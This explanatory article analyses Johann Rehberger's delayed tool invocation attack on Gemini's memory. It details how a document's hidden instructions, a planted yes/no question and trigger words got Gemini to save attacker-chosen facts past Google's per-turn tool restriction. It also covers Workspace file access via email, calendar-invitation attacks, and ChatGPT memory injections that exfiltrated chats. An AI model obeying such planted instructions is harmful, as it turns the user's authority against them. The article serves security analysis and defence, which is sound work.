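# Delayed tool invocation against Gemini's saved-information memory

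## Gemini's saved information and instructions hidden in documents

Since late 2024, Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, has been able to save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to corrupt this memory in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. A user asked Gemini to summarize a document containing hidden instructions. The summary ended with an offer to tell more, and when the user answered "yes", Gemini saved false facts about the user that the attacker had chosen. Google generally kept Gemini from using sensitive tools, which read private data or change something for the user, while it was processing text that might have come from a stranger. The attack got around this restriction by waiting for the user's answer. Google rated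 both the likelihood and the impact of the risk as low.

### What Gemini saved in 2025

Google launched "Saved info" on 19 November 2024, at first only in English and only for paying Gemini Advanced subscribers. Users could add an entry by typing it on a settings page or mentioning it in a chat, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests*. In chats, Google suggested starting with phrases such as "Remember" or "Keep in mind", according to Android Central's *Google's 'Saved Info' for Gemini can remember what you want, just ask*. Users could view, edit or delete their entries on the settings page.

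Rehberger paid for one month of Gemini Advanced to try the feature and reported the problem to Google in December, at most six weeks after the launch. He noted that Gemini showed a clear on-screen notice when it saved something, with a link to the list. Google says in its help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that replies influenced by a saved entry usually list "Your saved info" among their sources, though it admits that this label is sometimes wrong. Google also refuses to save entries that seem to break its terms of service, but this check would be unlikely to stop a false entry such as a wrong age.

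The help page's own examples include both a fact, that the user doesn't own a car, and a standing instruction to always give vegetarian recipes. Rehberger planted only absurd personal details, such as that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, but the memory he wrote to could also hold instructions.

### A food preference, step by step

Suppose a user types "I'm vegetarian, please remember that." The language model inside the assistant takes in and produces only text, so it can't write to a database itself. Instead, it produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the contents. Here, the tool call names the memory tool and includes a short sentence saying that the user is vegetarian. Software around the model saves the sentence and returns a note that the saving worked. The model then writes a reply such as "I'll remember that." The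 user's message and everything the assistant did in response, including the tool call, make up one conversation turn.

The user now asks what to cook tonight, which begins a second turn. The model has not changed since the first turn, and it can take that turn into account only because the software gives it the earlier exchange again along with the new question. The model's context is all the text it is given when it writes a reply: Google's standing instructions to Gemini, the earlier turns, any document it has read in this chat, and the latest message. Text that enters the context in one turn therefore normally remains there in the next. For example, Google notes in its help page on connected apps that if a user switches personalization off halfway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat as context.

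A new conversation the next day starts without any of this. In the early version of the feature, only the saved sentence carried over from the old chat. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini analyses the user's prompt and determines whether the user's saved instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. So when the user asks for a dinner idea, Gemini uses the saved line about being vegetarian and suggests meals without meat. The user doesn't need to mention the preference or even remember having stated it.

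That convenience also makes a false entry worse than a false statement in a chat. At the end of his demonstration, Rehberger asked Gemini how old he was, and Gemini answered from the planted entry, even though the question did not refer to the document.

### Memory in 2026

Google has expanded Gemini's memory since Rehberger attacked the saved-information feature. In the month of his post, Google let Gemini Advanced subscribers draw on whole past conversations as well as saved entries, as 9to5Google (2025) reported, and free accounts began to get saved information, according to Android Central's *Gemini's free version now supports saved info for personalized responses*. A year later, learning from past chats began to reach free users around the world, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026). In March 2026 Google renamed learning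 from past chats "memory" and added a tool for importing memories from rival assistants, as Sanglaji (2026) announced for the company in *Make the switch*. Google also brought the import tool to British users (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Memory was on by default when it reached Europe, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. By June, Gemini's voice mode could also use memory, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

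Gemini now has two stores. The older one is saved information, which Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "Instructions for Gemini" ("Saved info" in some regions). It holds what the user asked Gemini to keep, and the information stays there until the user deletes it. The other is Memory, which Gemini adds to without being asked. If Memory is on, Gemini goes through the user's past chats to generate what Google calls personalized insights, and it may use sensitive information from those chats. A user can keep something out of Memory by using a temporary chat.

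Since November 2026, Gemini has also had a Memory summary page. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that it sorts what Gemini has gathered under headings such as work, relationships and interests, lets the user edit or remove details, and keeps a history of changes. Officially, the page is for adults in the United States who have a paid Google AI plan and use English. Keverenge found that it also worked on a free account outside the country, in a web browser but not in the mobile app, so it is a little unclear exactly who has access.

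Gemini's saved information is no longer the plain list it was in 2024, though. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats, and the cats appeared in the summary in English. Gemini therefore writes the summary, and the user does not see the stored words. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact, it could no longer give the number of cats but could still say that the user had changed something about cats.

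Ellis also found that the summary draws on connected apps as well as chats, which complicates deletion. Google tells users who want to remove a detail that came from Gmail, for example, to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If they do only one, Gemini might still use the remaining copy, and a change made in the app itself may take days to take effect. According to Ellis, users who want to clear everything must turn Memory off, delete their chats and turn off the setting that records activity.

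The summary and its history of changes give users worried about planted facts a better overview than anything Gemini had in 2025. But the old way of saving began with a request from the user and ended with a notice, while Gemini needs no request to build a picture of the user from past chats and mailboxes. Rehberger's test doesn't show whether a stranger's email could plant a false detail in that picture, because he targeted the tool that saves on request.

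### Whose instruction is it?

Untrusted content is any text in the context that somebody other than the user may have written. This includes documents the user uploads, because people ask for summaries of things they didn't write and often haven't read, such as a report from a website, a contract from the other side, or a long email. Rehberger's demonstration used a text about Albert Einstein that was harmless except for the lines at its start.

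Older software keeps its instructions in its program code, separate from the documents it handles. If a letter contains the words "delete all files", a word processor only displays them. A language model instead receives the user's request and the document's text as one stream and works out what to do from all of it. Developers can put markers around the document or add a warning not to obey anything inside it, but these are also text in the stream, and an attacker can imitate them.

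In an indirect prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in untrusted content, and the model follows them. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as possible carriers. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that the attacker shares the material with a user, who then brings it to the model by referring to it in a prompt, without meaning any harm.

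*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey from October, puts the idea more formally. It defines the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), u is the user's message and d is data such as documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work with. In an indirect injection, the attacker places a text x in d and looks for the x most likely to produce a response that serves the attacker's goal. The same input can produce different replies, so an attack may work once and fail the next time.

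Their survey also ranks the kinds of text that a model reads, based on several vendors' documents. The user's messages and settings rank in the middle. Uploaded files, web pages and memories that an assistant extracts by itself rank at the bottom, with no authority to give instructions. Saved information seems to belong in the middle group because it holds the user's own instructions. If so, an attacker who moves a sentence from a document into saved information also raises its rank, and in the next conversation it has the same authority as something the user said. Damianakis and Psounis caution that vendors differ and that the ranking is not a standard, so Google may well handle Gemini's saved entries differently.

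Damianakis and Psounis write that the field now broadly regards prompt injection as "not solvable, only containable", and that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said as much in public since late 2025. They report that widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data, but they rely on earlier measurements by others and did not test the models of 2026. Their survey therefore doesn't show how often the current Gemini falls for a given trick, and the newest models may resist far more often than those of early 2025. They also conclude that even the strictest defences, which restrict what an assistant can do whatever the model produces, do not stop the model itself from confusing instructions with data.

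Part of the difficulty is that there are too many possible texts to train a model against them all or write a filter for each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10^250 possible texts just 50 tokens long. Most attempts do fail. Damianakis and Psounis examined the distinct entries in two public attack competitions and found that only about 2 percent reached their goal. I would not take much comfort from that figure, because contestants submit their failed experiments along with their finished work, whereas a real attacker can experiment in private and send only what worked.

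Such texts are already in circulation. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000, and a Google measurement showing that malicious injections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking anything.

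A developer who accepts that the model will sometimes mistake a document's words for the user's has to limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do while it is handling untrusted content. Google's rule on sensitive tools was such a restriction, and it covered the memory tool.

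## Google's rule on tool calls and how the attack got round it

Rehberger inferred the rule by hiding instructions in material that Gemini read and watching which tools it then called. He began in November 2023, when the assistant was still named Bard. It could already use other Google services through tools known as extensions, which looked up flights, hotels, videos or the user's email.

His target was a weakness that security researchers call the confused deputy, in which an outsider gets a program to use somebody else's authority for the outsider's purposes. For example, a stranger can't open a user's mailbox, but anybody can send an email to it. If an assistant with access to the mailbox reads the email and follows the instructions in it, the stranger has used the user's access. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes two such cases in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one, an injection stole a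 user's email through a plug-in from the automation company Zapier. In the other, a web page used a plug-in called Chat with Code to make a user's private GitHub repositories public. The Zapier plug-in afterwards asked for confirmation before sending an email, and OpenAI removed Chat with Code.

Google handled Gemini differently, which Rehberger noticed because some of his planted tool calls ran while one kind did not.

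### Four extensions called, Workspace left alone

Rehberger described the test in *Google Gemini*, a February 2024 post on Embrace The Red. One way he delivered the attack was through an image that Gemini analysed for the user. The attack could make Gemini call the Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions, and in one attempt Gemini called four extensions in a single reply. Gemini did not call the Workspace extension, which opens the user's emails and documents.

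Gemini's calls to Flights and Hotels went through, which shows that it had taken in the hidden instructions and was following them, but the call to Workspace did not. Flights and Hotels return public information, whereas Workspace returns private material. Rehberger concluded that Google had foreseen the attack and that, once untrusted content enters the context, Gemini will not call some tools in the same conversation turn.

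Under the rule as Rehberger inferred it, Gemini can't use sensitive tools in a turn when untrusted content enters the context. Other tools remain available. The rule depends only on the current turn, so content that entered the context in earlier turns makes no difference.

A missing tool call doesn't show what prevented it. Google's software might leave Workspace off the list of tools offered to the model in such a turn, or it might offer the tool and reject the call. Google might also have trained or instructed the model not to make the call, with no check in the software. The difference matters because cleverer wording can overcome a trained habit, but a check in program code applies whatever the model writes. An unsigned summary of Rehberger's 2026 talk, *Delayed Tool Invocation*, reports that Gemini called many other tools during his injections but consistently left Workspace alone.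 This suggests a check in the software, though a well-trained model could behave in the same way.

Nicolas Lidzborski, a Google engineer who works on Workspace security, spoke at the same conference as Rehberger in March 2026. According to the summary *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, he recommended that the software around the model track where data came from and restrict later actions accordingly. This 2026 recommendation may not match what Rehberger ran into more than two years earlier.

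MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues attack techniques. Its entry *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* describes controls that keep an assistant from using particular tools or data sources during a turn with untrusted data in context. This description fits Google's rule but adds no new evidence about Gemini, because MITRE's case study for the technique is Rehberger's own demonstration, as the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation* shows.

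Better support comes from *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), in which a separate team attacked Gemini with calendar invitations. The team reported its results to Google on 22 February 2025, less than two weeks after Rehberger's memory post. The paper describes Gemini as a set of agents, each with its own tools, under one language model, called the orchestrator, that plans the work. Only the orchestrator can start an agent. Each agent's context is private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry therefore can't make the calendar agent start the agent that controls the lights.

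Nassi and colleagues got past this by making the calendar agent include the attacker's instruction in its output, which passed it to the orchestrator. When the user later said something like "thanks", Gemini opened a window or switched on a boiler in the test home. So a second team found that Gemini blocked an immediate call but allowed a later one.

The two accounts don't fully match. Rehberger's image made Gemini call several unrelated extensions at once in 2023, whereas Nassi and colleagues describe a barrier between all agents, whether or not they handle private data. Google may have tightened the rule in the meantime, or Gemini may handle an image that the user puts directly into the chat differently from a calendar entry that an agent fetches. Neither team had Google's code, so the rule's exact limits can only be inferred.

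### The user's topic as a possible switch

According to *Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger said in his talk on 4 March 2026 that he had found that an injection could call Workspace in the same turn if the user's own message mentioned email or the calendar. If the message was about something else, the attacker had to wait for the next turn. He hypothesises that Gemini activates a sensitive tool when the user's words show an intention to use it.

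The condition then needs a second part. A sensitive tool is available in turn t if U(t) = 0, or if the user's message in that turn is about the tool's subject.

Google might have wanted such an exception so that ordinary requests would work. Suppose a user asks Gemini to find the latest email from a landlord and check whether the proposed date is free. The email is untrusted content because the landlord wrote it. If reading it locked every sensitive tool for the rest of the turn, Gemini could not check the calendar and the request would fail. Unlocking the tools the user has asked about avoids this, but it also unlocks them for anybody whose email Gemini reads while carrying out the request.

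Rehberger then tested whether an attacker could also supply the sign of the user's intention. He gave a document a title that read like a request to broadcast something in the living room, and a Google Home speaker played his message. He suspects that the title became part of the context and that the check treated it as the user's request. If so, the exception is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can write both the text that makes the tool available and the text that misuses it.

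All of this is a hypothesis based on Gemini's behaviour, since Rehberger had no access to the code. The details come second-hand. *Delayed Tool Invocation* and a longer summary made from the talk's transcript, *Your Agent Works for Me Now*, differ on whether one of the memory demonstrations attacked Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. Both present the delayed technique as new, though Rehberger had published it two years earlier. The general idea is certainly his own, because the talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), mentions "intent activation tricks" that get past existing defences.

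### An email that waited for the next request

In November 2023, Rehberger found that Gemini would not call Workspace during an injection, so he tried planting an instruction in one turn that would take effect in a later one. He noted that the technique was already familiar, but he wanted to know whether it could make Gemini open a user's private files without the user knowingly allowing it.

Rehberger wrote an email and asked Gemini to retrieve it, as a victim might. In it, he described the opening as preliminary and told Gemini to print the real content, which he said was one sentence. That sentence, the planted instruction, told Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then use Workspace to look for a document about cats in the user's Google Drive and print its whole text. He used his own document in place of a file that a victim would want to keep private.

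Gemini printed the sentence as part of its answer. When the user made another request, Gemini called Workspace, found the document and brought its text into the chat. The user had not asked for the document, and the trigger condition was so broad that any further request would have met it.

The email arrived in turn 1, so U(1) = 1 and the rule kept the attacker from using Workspace. In turn 2 the user typed a message and no untrusted content arrived, so U(2) = 0 and Workspace was available again. The planted instruction was still in the context, so turn 2 was the first turn in which the attack had both the instruction and the tool it needed.

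A rule without this gap would make sensitive tools available in turn t only if U had been 0 in every turn up to and including t. This would heavily restrict users. Somebody who had asked Gemini to summarize an email could not then have it add the meeting to a calendar, or save a preference, without starting a new chat. Google's narrower rule allows such conversations and still stops the simplest injections, which ask for the tool call at once. Rehberger called the approach interesting and said that other vendors had not yet adopted it.

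The email demonstration doesn't fit the 2026 hypothesis perfectly. The user's first message was about an email, so under that hypothesis Workspace should already have been available to an injection in the same turn. Rehberger doesn't report trying an immediate command in that email, so the delay may have been unnecessary in this case, or Google may have changed the check between 2023 and 2026. The image test is clearer evidence that Gemini withheld Workspace, while the email is evidence that a planted instruction can persist into the next turn and trigger a sensitive tool there.

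*Your Agent Works for Me Now* adds that Google's security team reproduced the attack, so Rehberger's own recording isn't the only evidence for it. He sent the team an email containing the planted instruction, and Gemini called Workspace in the next turn.

The damage was limited, as Rehberger said at the time. The document's text appeared in the user's own chat, and the attacker received nothing. Earlier, an injection could get data out by making the assistant display an image from the attacker's server with private data in the image's web address, so that loading the image delivered the data. Google had already closed that route in Gemini. Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red that the impact would be high if somebody found another way to leak data or if Google added an extension that could write something.

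He reported the bypass to Google in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. When he published the post in February 2024, he did not know how Google planned to deal with it. Nine months later, Google gave Gemini the saved-information tool, which could write data.

### The same delay used on the memory tool

Rehberger had spent part of 2024 on the memory feature of ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced that May. He didn't need to delay the tool call there, because he found that websites, documents and images could make ChatGPT call its memory tool directly, and OpenAI had decided not to ask users for confirmation before ChatGPT saved a memory. One planted memory made ChatGPT refuse to answer anything from then on. Another made it send the user's conversations to an attacker in every later chat, without any further contact.

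Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red that Google's restriction "appears to also apply to the memory tool", which would block a direct call to Gemini's memory, but he doesn't describe a direct attempt that failed. He tested the feature in the autumn of 2024. When he reported the problem that December, Google had known about the underlying technique for more than a year. He published the memory attack on 10 February 2025, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a record of it dated the next day. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an AI-generated text, describes the corruption as permanent, which is too strong because a user who finds a false entry can delete it.

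The attack began when the user uploaded a document and asked for a summary, which brought the attacker's text into the context. The document's harmless text about Einstein gave Gemini something real to summarize, so that the result would look normal. Because the document was untrusted content, U was 1 and Gemini should not have called the memory tool in this turn. The attack didn't require a tool call at this point. The hidden lines asked only for certain words in the summary, which a rule about tool calls does not block.

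Gemini summarized the Einstein text and then added the planted instruction to its own reply. Gemini later followed this instruction, which told it to save a list of facts about the user if the user answered with one of three short words.

The attack has Gemini print the instruction where the user can read it, even though the instruction is already in the document the model has processed. Rehberger's email did the same, as did the calendar invitations of Nassi and colleagues. The description of Gemini by Nassi and colleagues suggests one possible reason. If the part of the system that reads the document keeps its context private, only the text it outputs reaches the model that decides on tool calls, so the instruction would have to be printed to get there. It is unclear whether Gemini handled uploaded documents this way in 2024.

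Rehberger's 2026 talk suggests another reason. He had seen the attack succeed more often when the reply repeated the instruction, and *Delayed Tool Invocation* links this to a Google paper from the same year, which found that stating a request twice improves the performance of models that don't reason before they answer. On this view, the repetition makes the model give more weight to the instruction. The model may also be more likely to act on a sentence in its own earlier reply than on the same sentence in a stranger's file. Both explanations could be true, and Rehberger did not run the test that would separate them, in which the instruction appears in the document but not in the reply.

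After the planted instruction, Gemini ended its reply by claiming to know much more about Einstein and asking whether the user would like to hear it. The question prompts the user to reply, when they might otherwise close the chat after getting the summary. Because it is a yes-or-no question, the attacker can predict the answer. It also gives the user something harmless to think about, just below the one passage that would have revealed the attack.

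The user typed "yes", which met the trigger condition. It also started a new turn in which no untrusted content arrived, so the restriction no longer applied. According to Rehberger, Gemini treated the save as a direct request from the user because the last message did come from the user. The user had meant "yes" as a request to read more about Einstein.

The 2026 hypothesis that Gemini unlocks sensitive tools according to the user's topic doesn't by itself explain why a bare "yes" worked, since "yes" names no topic. The check may also have covered Gemini's previous message, which mentioned saving a memory. Or the topic may matter only while untrusted content is arriving, and the memory tool is on in every other turn. The second explanation is simpler and agrees with the condition given earlier, but the demonstration fits both.

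Gemini called the memory tool and saved the attacker's facts, including the false age, the belief in a flat earth, a nickname, and a taste for ice cream and cookies. This step gave the attack a lasting effect, because everything the attacker had planted until then was in the context of one chat and would have disappeared with it. Once the facts were in the user's saved information, they no longer depended on the document, the summary or the trigger.

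To check whether the save had worked, Rehberger opened the list of saved information and found the entries there, which shows that it had. He then asked Gemini how old he was, and it gave the planted age. This answer is weaker evidence, because he doesn't specify in the post whether he started a new chat before asking. In the old chat, the age would still have been in the context, so Gemini could have answered correctly without using its memory.

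### Why "no" was on the list

Rehberger chose "yes", "sure" and "no" as the trigger words. An interested user would type one of the first two. If those had been the only triggers, a user who had read enough about Einstein could have escaped the attack by declining the offer. Because "no" was also a trigger, declining had the same effect as accepting.

So the question needed only to get an answer. This makes the attack easier to reuse, since the attacker needn't know what interests the victim. A user who distrusted the offer and refused it, as most advice about suspicious messages recommends, would still have met the trigger condition. The safe responses were to leave the chat or to type something that Gemini would not match with any of the three words.

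However, Rehberger reports only the run with "yes". The wording of the planted instruction suggests that "no" would also have worked, but Gemini might have taken "no" as declining the save as well as the offer about Einstein. It might also have followed the condition literally and saved the information. A test with "no" would have been valuable, because a success could not be explained as Gemini mistaking agreement to one thing for agreement to another.

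The 2023 email had an even wider trigger, since any new request would set it off. Nassi and colleagues used both narrow and wide triggers. They used short courtesies to control the windows and the boiler, and almost any English word to delete a calendar event. Three trigger words are few by comparison, but the question just before them made the user likely to reply with one.

### What Rehberger did not show

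Rehberger gave no success rate. He showed an attack that worked, without reporting how many attempts he made or how many failed. For a user who has uploaded a poisoned document, the chance of a false memory is roughly the product of three others:

P(false memory) = P(Gemini prints the instruction and the question) × P(the user answers with a trigger word) × P(Gemini then saves the facts)

Each factor depends on the earlier steps having happened. The demonstration shows that the first and third were above zero for one document and one version of Gemini. It gives no information about the second, because Rehberger played the user himself and knew what to type. A single successful demonstration is consistent with each factor being 0.9, which gives a product of about 0.73, or 0.3, which gives a product under 0.03. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, Lidzborski said in 2026 that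 the same attack may work only once in ten tries, so Google has to run each one many times. An attacker can make up for such odds by sending out many documents, but they matter a great deal in judging the danger to one user.

The user also had to reply in the same chat, because the planted instruction was in that chat's context and had no effect on other conversations. A user who read the summary and closed the window would have been safe, even if they later started a new chat. Rehberger thought getting people to continue was "probably not that difficult" and compared the attack to phishing. That seems fair for a chat assistant that ends its answer with a question, but he didn't test it on anyone.

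The attack could have a lasting effect only if the user overlooked two visible signs of it. The first was the planted instruction, which appeared in plain language in the summary, between the Einstein text and the closing question. Rehberger expected users to miss such a sentence more easily as models handle longer texts and write longer replies. The second was Gemini's usual notice that it had saved something, which came too late to prevent the save but gave an attentive user the chance to undo it within seconds.

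The ChatGPT work shows that an attacker can do much more with standing instructions than with false personal details, but Rehberger did not plant standing instructions in Gemini. His demonstration therefore shows that a stranger could write to Gemini's memory, but not how far Gemini would have obeyed a hostile instruction stored there. Google rated the risk as low, and Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant.

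The result may also have been hard to repeat. Nassi and colleagues included false memories among the threats in their 2025 study, but the paper cites Rehberger's demonstration and includes none of their own. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later report by Yair's company, SafeBreach, says that the team's delayed instructions had worked on Gemini's tools in general but had failed to save a memory or schedule recurring actions, possibly because Google checked those two long-term features more strictly. The team used invitations, emails and shared files, while Rehberger used an uploaded document, so the delivery method may explain the difference. It could equally be the wording, or a change Google made between the two sets of tests.

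## What a delayed trigger is and whether the user's reply counts as consent

Delayed tool invocation has four parts. An attacker gets an instruction into the chat, the instruction stays in the context after the turn in which the model read it, it names a trigger condition such as the user typing "yes", and the model makes the tool call the attacker wanted once that condition is met. An attack that lacks any of these parts is of a different kind. With no trigger condition, Gemini would have tried to save the false facts at once and run into Google's restriction. The attacker could still have influenced what Gemini wrote later in the chat without a tool call, but could not have changed anything outside it.

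MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has listed the technique as AML.T0094 since November 2025. MITRE defines it as giving an AI system instructions to follow when something happens later, such as a keyword or simply the next interaction, in order to "evade detection or bypass controls". This is broader than Rehberger's technique, because the delayed instruction needn't lead to a tool call. MITRE's case study of his 2023 email classifies the delay as a way of evading defences and the later call to Workspace as a way of gaining higher privileges. MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated", whereas some other entries are rated "Realized". This seems to mean that researchers have shown it works but that MITRE has no record of criminals using it.

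### How it differs from other attacks

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers any malicious prompt that makes a model act in unintended ways, so delayed tool invocation is a special case of it. Ordinarily, the model acts in the same turn that it reads the attacker's text, as Gemini did when Rehberger's image made it call four extensions.

*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides a delayed attack into injection, storage, trigger and execution, which nearly matches the four parts above. It mainly covers instructions stored in long-term memory or a document database that can persist across many sessions, whereas Rehberger's planted instruction was confined to a single chat.

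A false memory can also do harm long after the attack, but it doesn't need a trigger condition. In a ChatGPT case that MITRE records, the attacker hid a prompt in the header of a shared Google Doc, in tiny type that matched the background. When the user referred to the document, ChatGPT immediately saved false memories, which could then affect any reply they were relevant to, in any chat.

An attacker can also train a trigger into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by tampering with its training data or with the model itself. MITRE lists both methods among the usual ways to keep access to an AI system. Such a trigger would work for every user of the model without needing a document, and would survive the deletion of any chat or memory. Rehberger didn't change Gemini's model, so "yes" had no special effect in a new chat.

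Malware that waits before it runs is much older. MITRE's *Delay Execution* (2025) includes the attack on 3CX, a maker of business phone software, in which the malware picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and stayed idle until then. Another program, GlassWorm, waited 15 minutes. Such delays can outlast an automated analysis, which runs a suspicious program for only a limited time. In Gemini, the length of the delay didn't matter, and a "yes" typed two seconds after the summary was late enough. Malware can also check the clock and start by itself, whereas a planted instruction is only text and has no effect until the user sends another message.

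### One delay before the save and another after it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, describe a general pattern they call a sleeper attack. The attacker's text enters in one turn and remains available to the model, but the attacker achieves the goal only in a later turn. In one of their examples, a web page contains a hidden instruction that takes effect when an AI agent next uses its email tool. The agent then looks up the user's balance on the payment service Venmo and emails it to the attacker.

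The Gemini attack fits this pattern in two ways. If the attacker's goal is to get false facts saved, the document plants the instruction in one turn and the user's "yes" triggers it in the next, so k = 1. If the goal is to have Gemini mislead the user, saving the false facts is the planting stage, and the attack succeeds when the user asks a question that makes Gemini use one of them, which may be months and many chats later.

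Li and colleagues treat these as separate strategies, which they call latent instruction planting, in which a hidden command is meant to take effect later, and persistent information corruption, in which the model later relies on something false. Rehberger used the first to bring about the second. Li and colleagues also describe a variant in which the planted instruction makes the agent ask the user for information that the attack still lacks. The question about Einstein looks similar, but the attacker already had all the facts to be saved and needed only a reply.

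Nassi and colleagues likewise distinguish poisoning Gemini's short-term context from poisoning its long-term memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that Nassi co-wrote, treats persistence as a separate stage after the attacker's text enters the system. In the essay's example, a malicious invitation persists because it stays in the user's calendar, where the assistant can read it again. Rehberger's document was not kept anywhere the assistant could read it again, so his attack needed the save to memory in order to persist.

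After the save, the attacker needs nothing more from the user, so the reply is the only point at which the user might have agreed to the save or its later effects.

### The argument that "yes" did not authorize the save

Rehberger's question in 2023, as he put it in Embrace The Red, was whether Gemini would call Workspace without the user "explicitly and knowingly authorizing the action". The word "knowingly" carries most of the argument against treating the reply as permission, which runs as follows:

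1. A person consents to an act only if they know what the act is.
2. When the user typed "yes", they knew only of an offer to hear more about Einstein.
3. The user therefore did not consent to Gemini saving facts about them.
4. Gemini may write to saved information only with the user's consent.
5. The save was therefore unauthorized.

The first premise is too strong, because someone who tells an assistant to tidy up their calendar consents to changes they haven't seen and couldn't list. A weaker premise is enough, namely that the act has to fall within what the person understood themselves to be agreeing to. Moving a meeting is part of tidying a calendar, but recording that the user is 102 years old is not part of telling them about Einstein.

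People normally use "yes" to answer the question they have just read, and Gemini's last sentence asked about Einstein. A defender of Gemini could say that the word had two possible meanings because Gemini's reply also contained the planted line, which linked "yes" to a save, but that line wasn't a question.

The fourth premise fits saved information, which Google introduced as a place for things that users ask Gemini to keep. It doesn't fit Memory, the newer store, because Gemini adds to it without being asked. A user who leaves Memory on has given general permission, so the argument would have to show that this permission doesn't cover facts dictated by a stranger. It doesn't seem to, since Google presents Memory as something Gemini learns from the user's own chats, but this is a different argument and depends on what users understand the setting to do.

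The user typed the "yes" themselves. But according to the abstract of a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a conference on AI agents, a service may be able to confirm that a request comes with valid credentials without establishing whether a human consented to what the agent is doing. Gemini apparently treated the user's presence in the chat as evidence of agreement.

### The confused deputy

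*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this kind of mistake its name. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics about its own use there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer chose the billing file for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes replaced the billing records.

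According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer and another from Tymshare, and it couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. Simple checks would not have worked well, because a ban on writing to the directory would have blocked people with legitimate access, and a list of forbidden files would have needed constant updating. Tymshare's programmers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

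Gemini was in a similar position because it had the user's authority to write to their memory while processing text from the document's author. Google's rule on sensitive tools resembled Tymshare's repair because it withheld part of the user's authority, but it did so only for the turn in which Gemini read the document.

Definitions of the term differ on whether this is enough. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when the user lacks access to something that the agent can reach. For example, an employee asks for everybody's salary, and an agent with access to the personnel database supplies the list. Gemini's user was allowed to change their own saved information, so the attack falls outside this definition.

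The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is broader. It requires only that injected content gets an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal, which the Gemini attack clearly does. This version seems more useful here because the person without permission is the document's author, who isn't a user of the assistant. The paper also calls for every step an agent takes to be traceable to a human grant of authority. That would help against many attacks, but it might not have caught this one, because tracing the save back would have led to a real message from the real user.

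*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent decides what to do based on the text in front of it, with some randomness, and that the attacker's request arrives as part of a document. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, wrote to exactly the file the customer had named, and was confused only about whose permission it was using. Gemini also seems to have misunderstood what the user wanted, so cleanly separating authorities would solve only part of the problem.

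Hardy's preferred remedy was for programs to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for their own file, which the compiler couldn't have used to overwrite the billing records. In the Gemini attack, the document supplied the facts and the user supplied what passed for permission. Under Hardy's approach, the user's permission would have had to identify particular facts, which a bare "yes" doesn't do.

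### Five ways the user might respond

The argument is easiest to make for a user who misses the planted line, because they know of only one offer and accept it. People can be bound by contracts they signed without reading, but they know when they sign that they are agreeing to terms of some kind. This user thought they were continuing a conversation about a physicist. Although the line was there to read, they had little reason to search a summary for terms, since people ask for summaries in order to read less.

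A user who reads the line and types "yes" anyway is harder to judge. The second premise is now false, so the argument doesn't show that the save was unauthorized. But the save may still be unauthorized, because knowing what will happen may not be enough for consent. Somebody who found the flat-earth entry funny and wanted Gemini to keep it has consented. Somebody who took the line for a stray piece of the document didn't realize it would do anything, so their case is roughly the same as the first user's. Somebody who noticed something odd and still wanted to hear about Einstein was careless but didn't ask Gemini to save anything.

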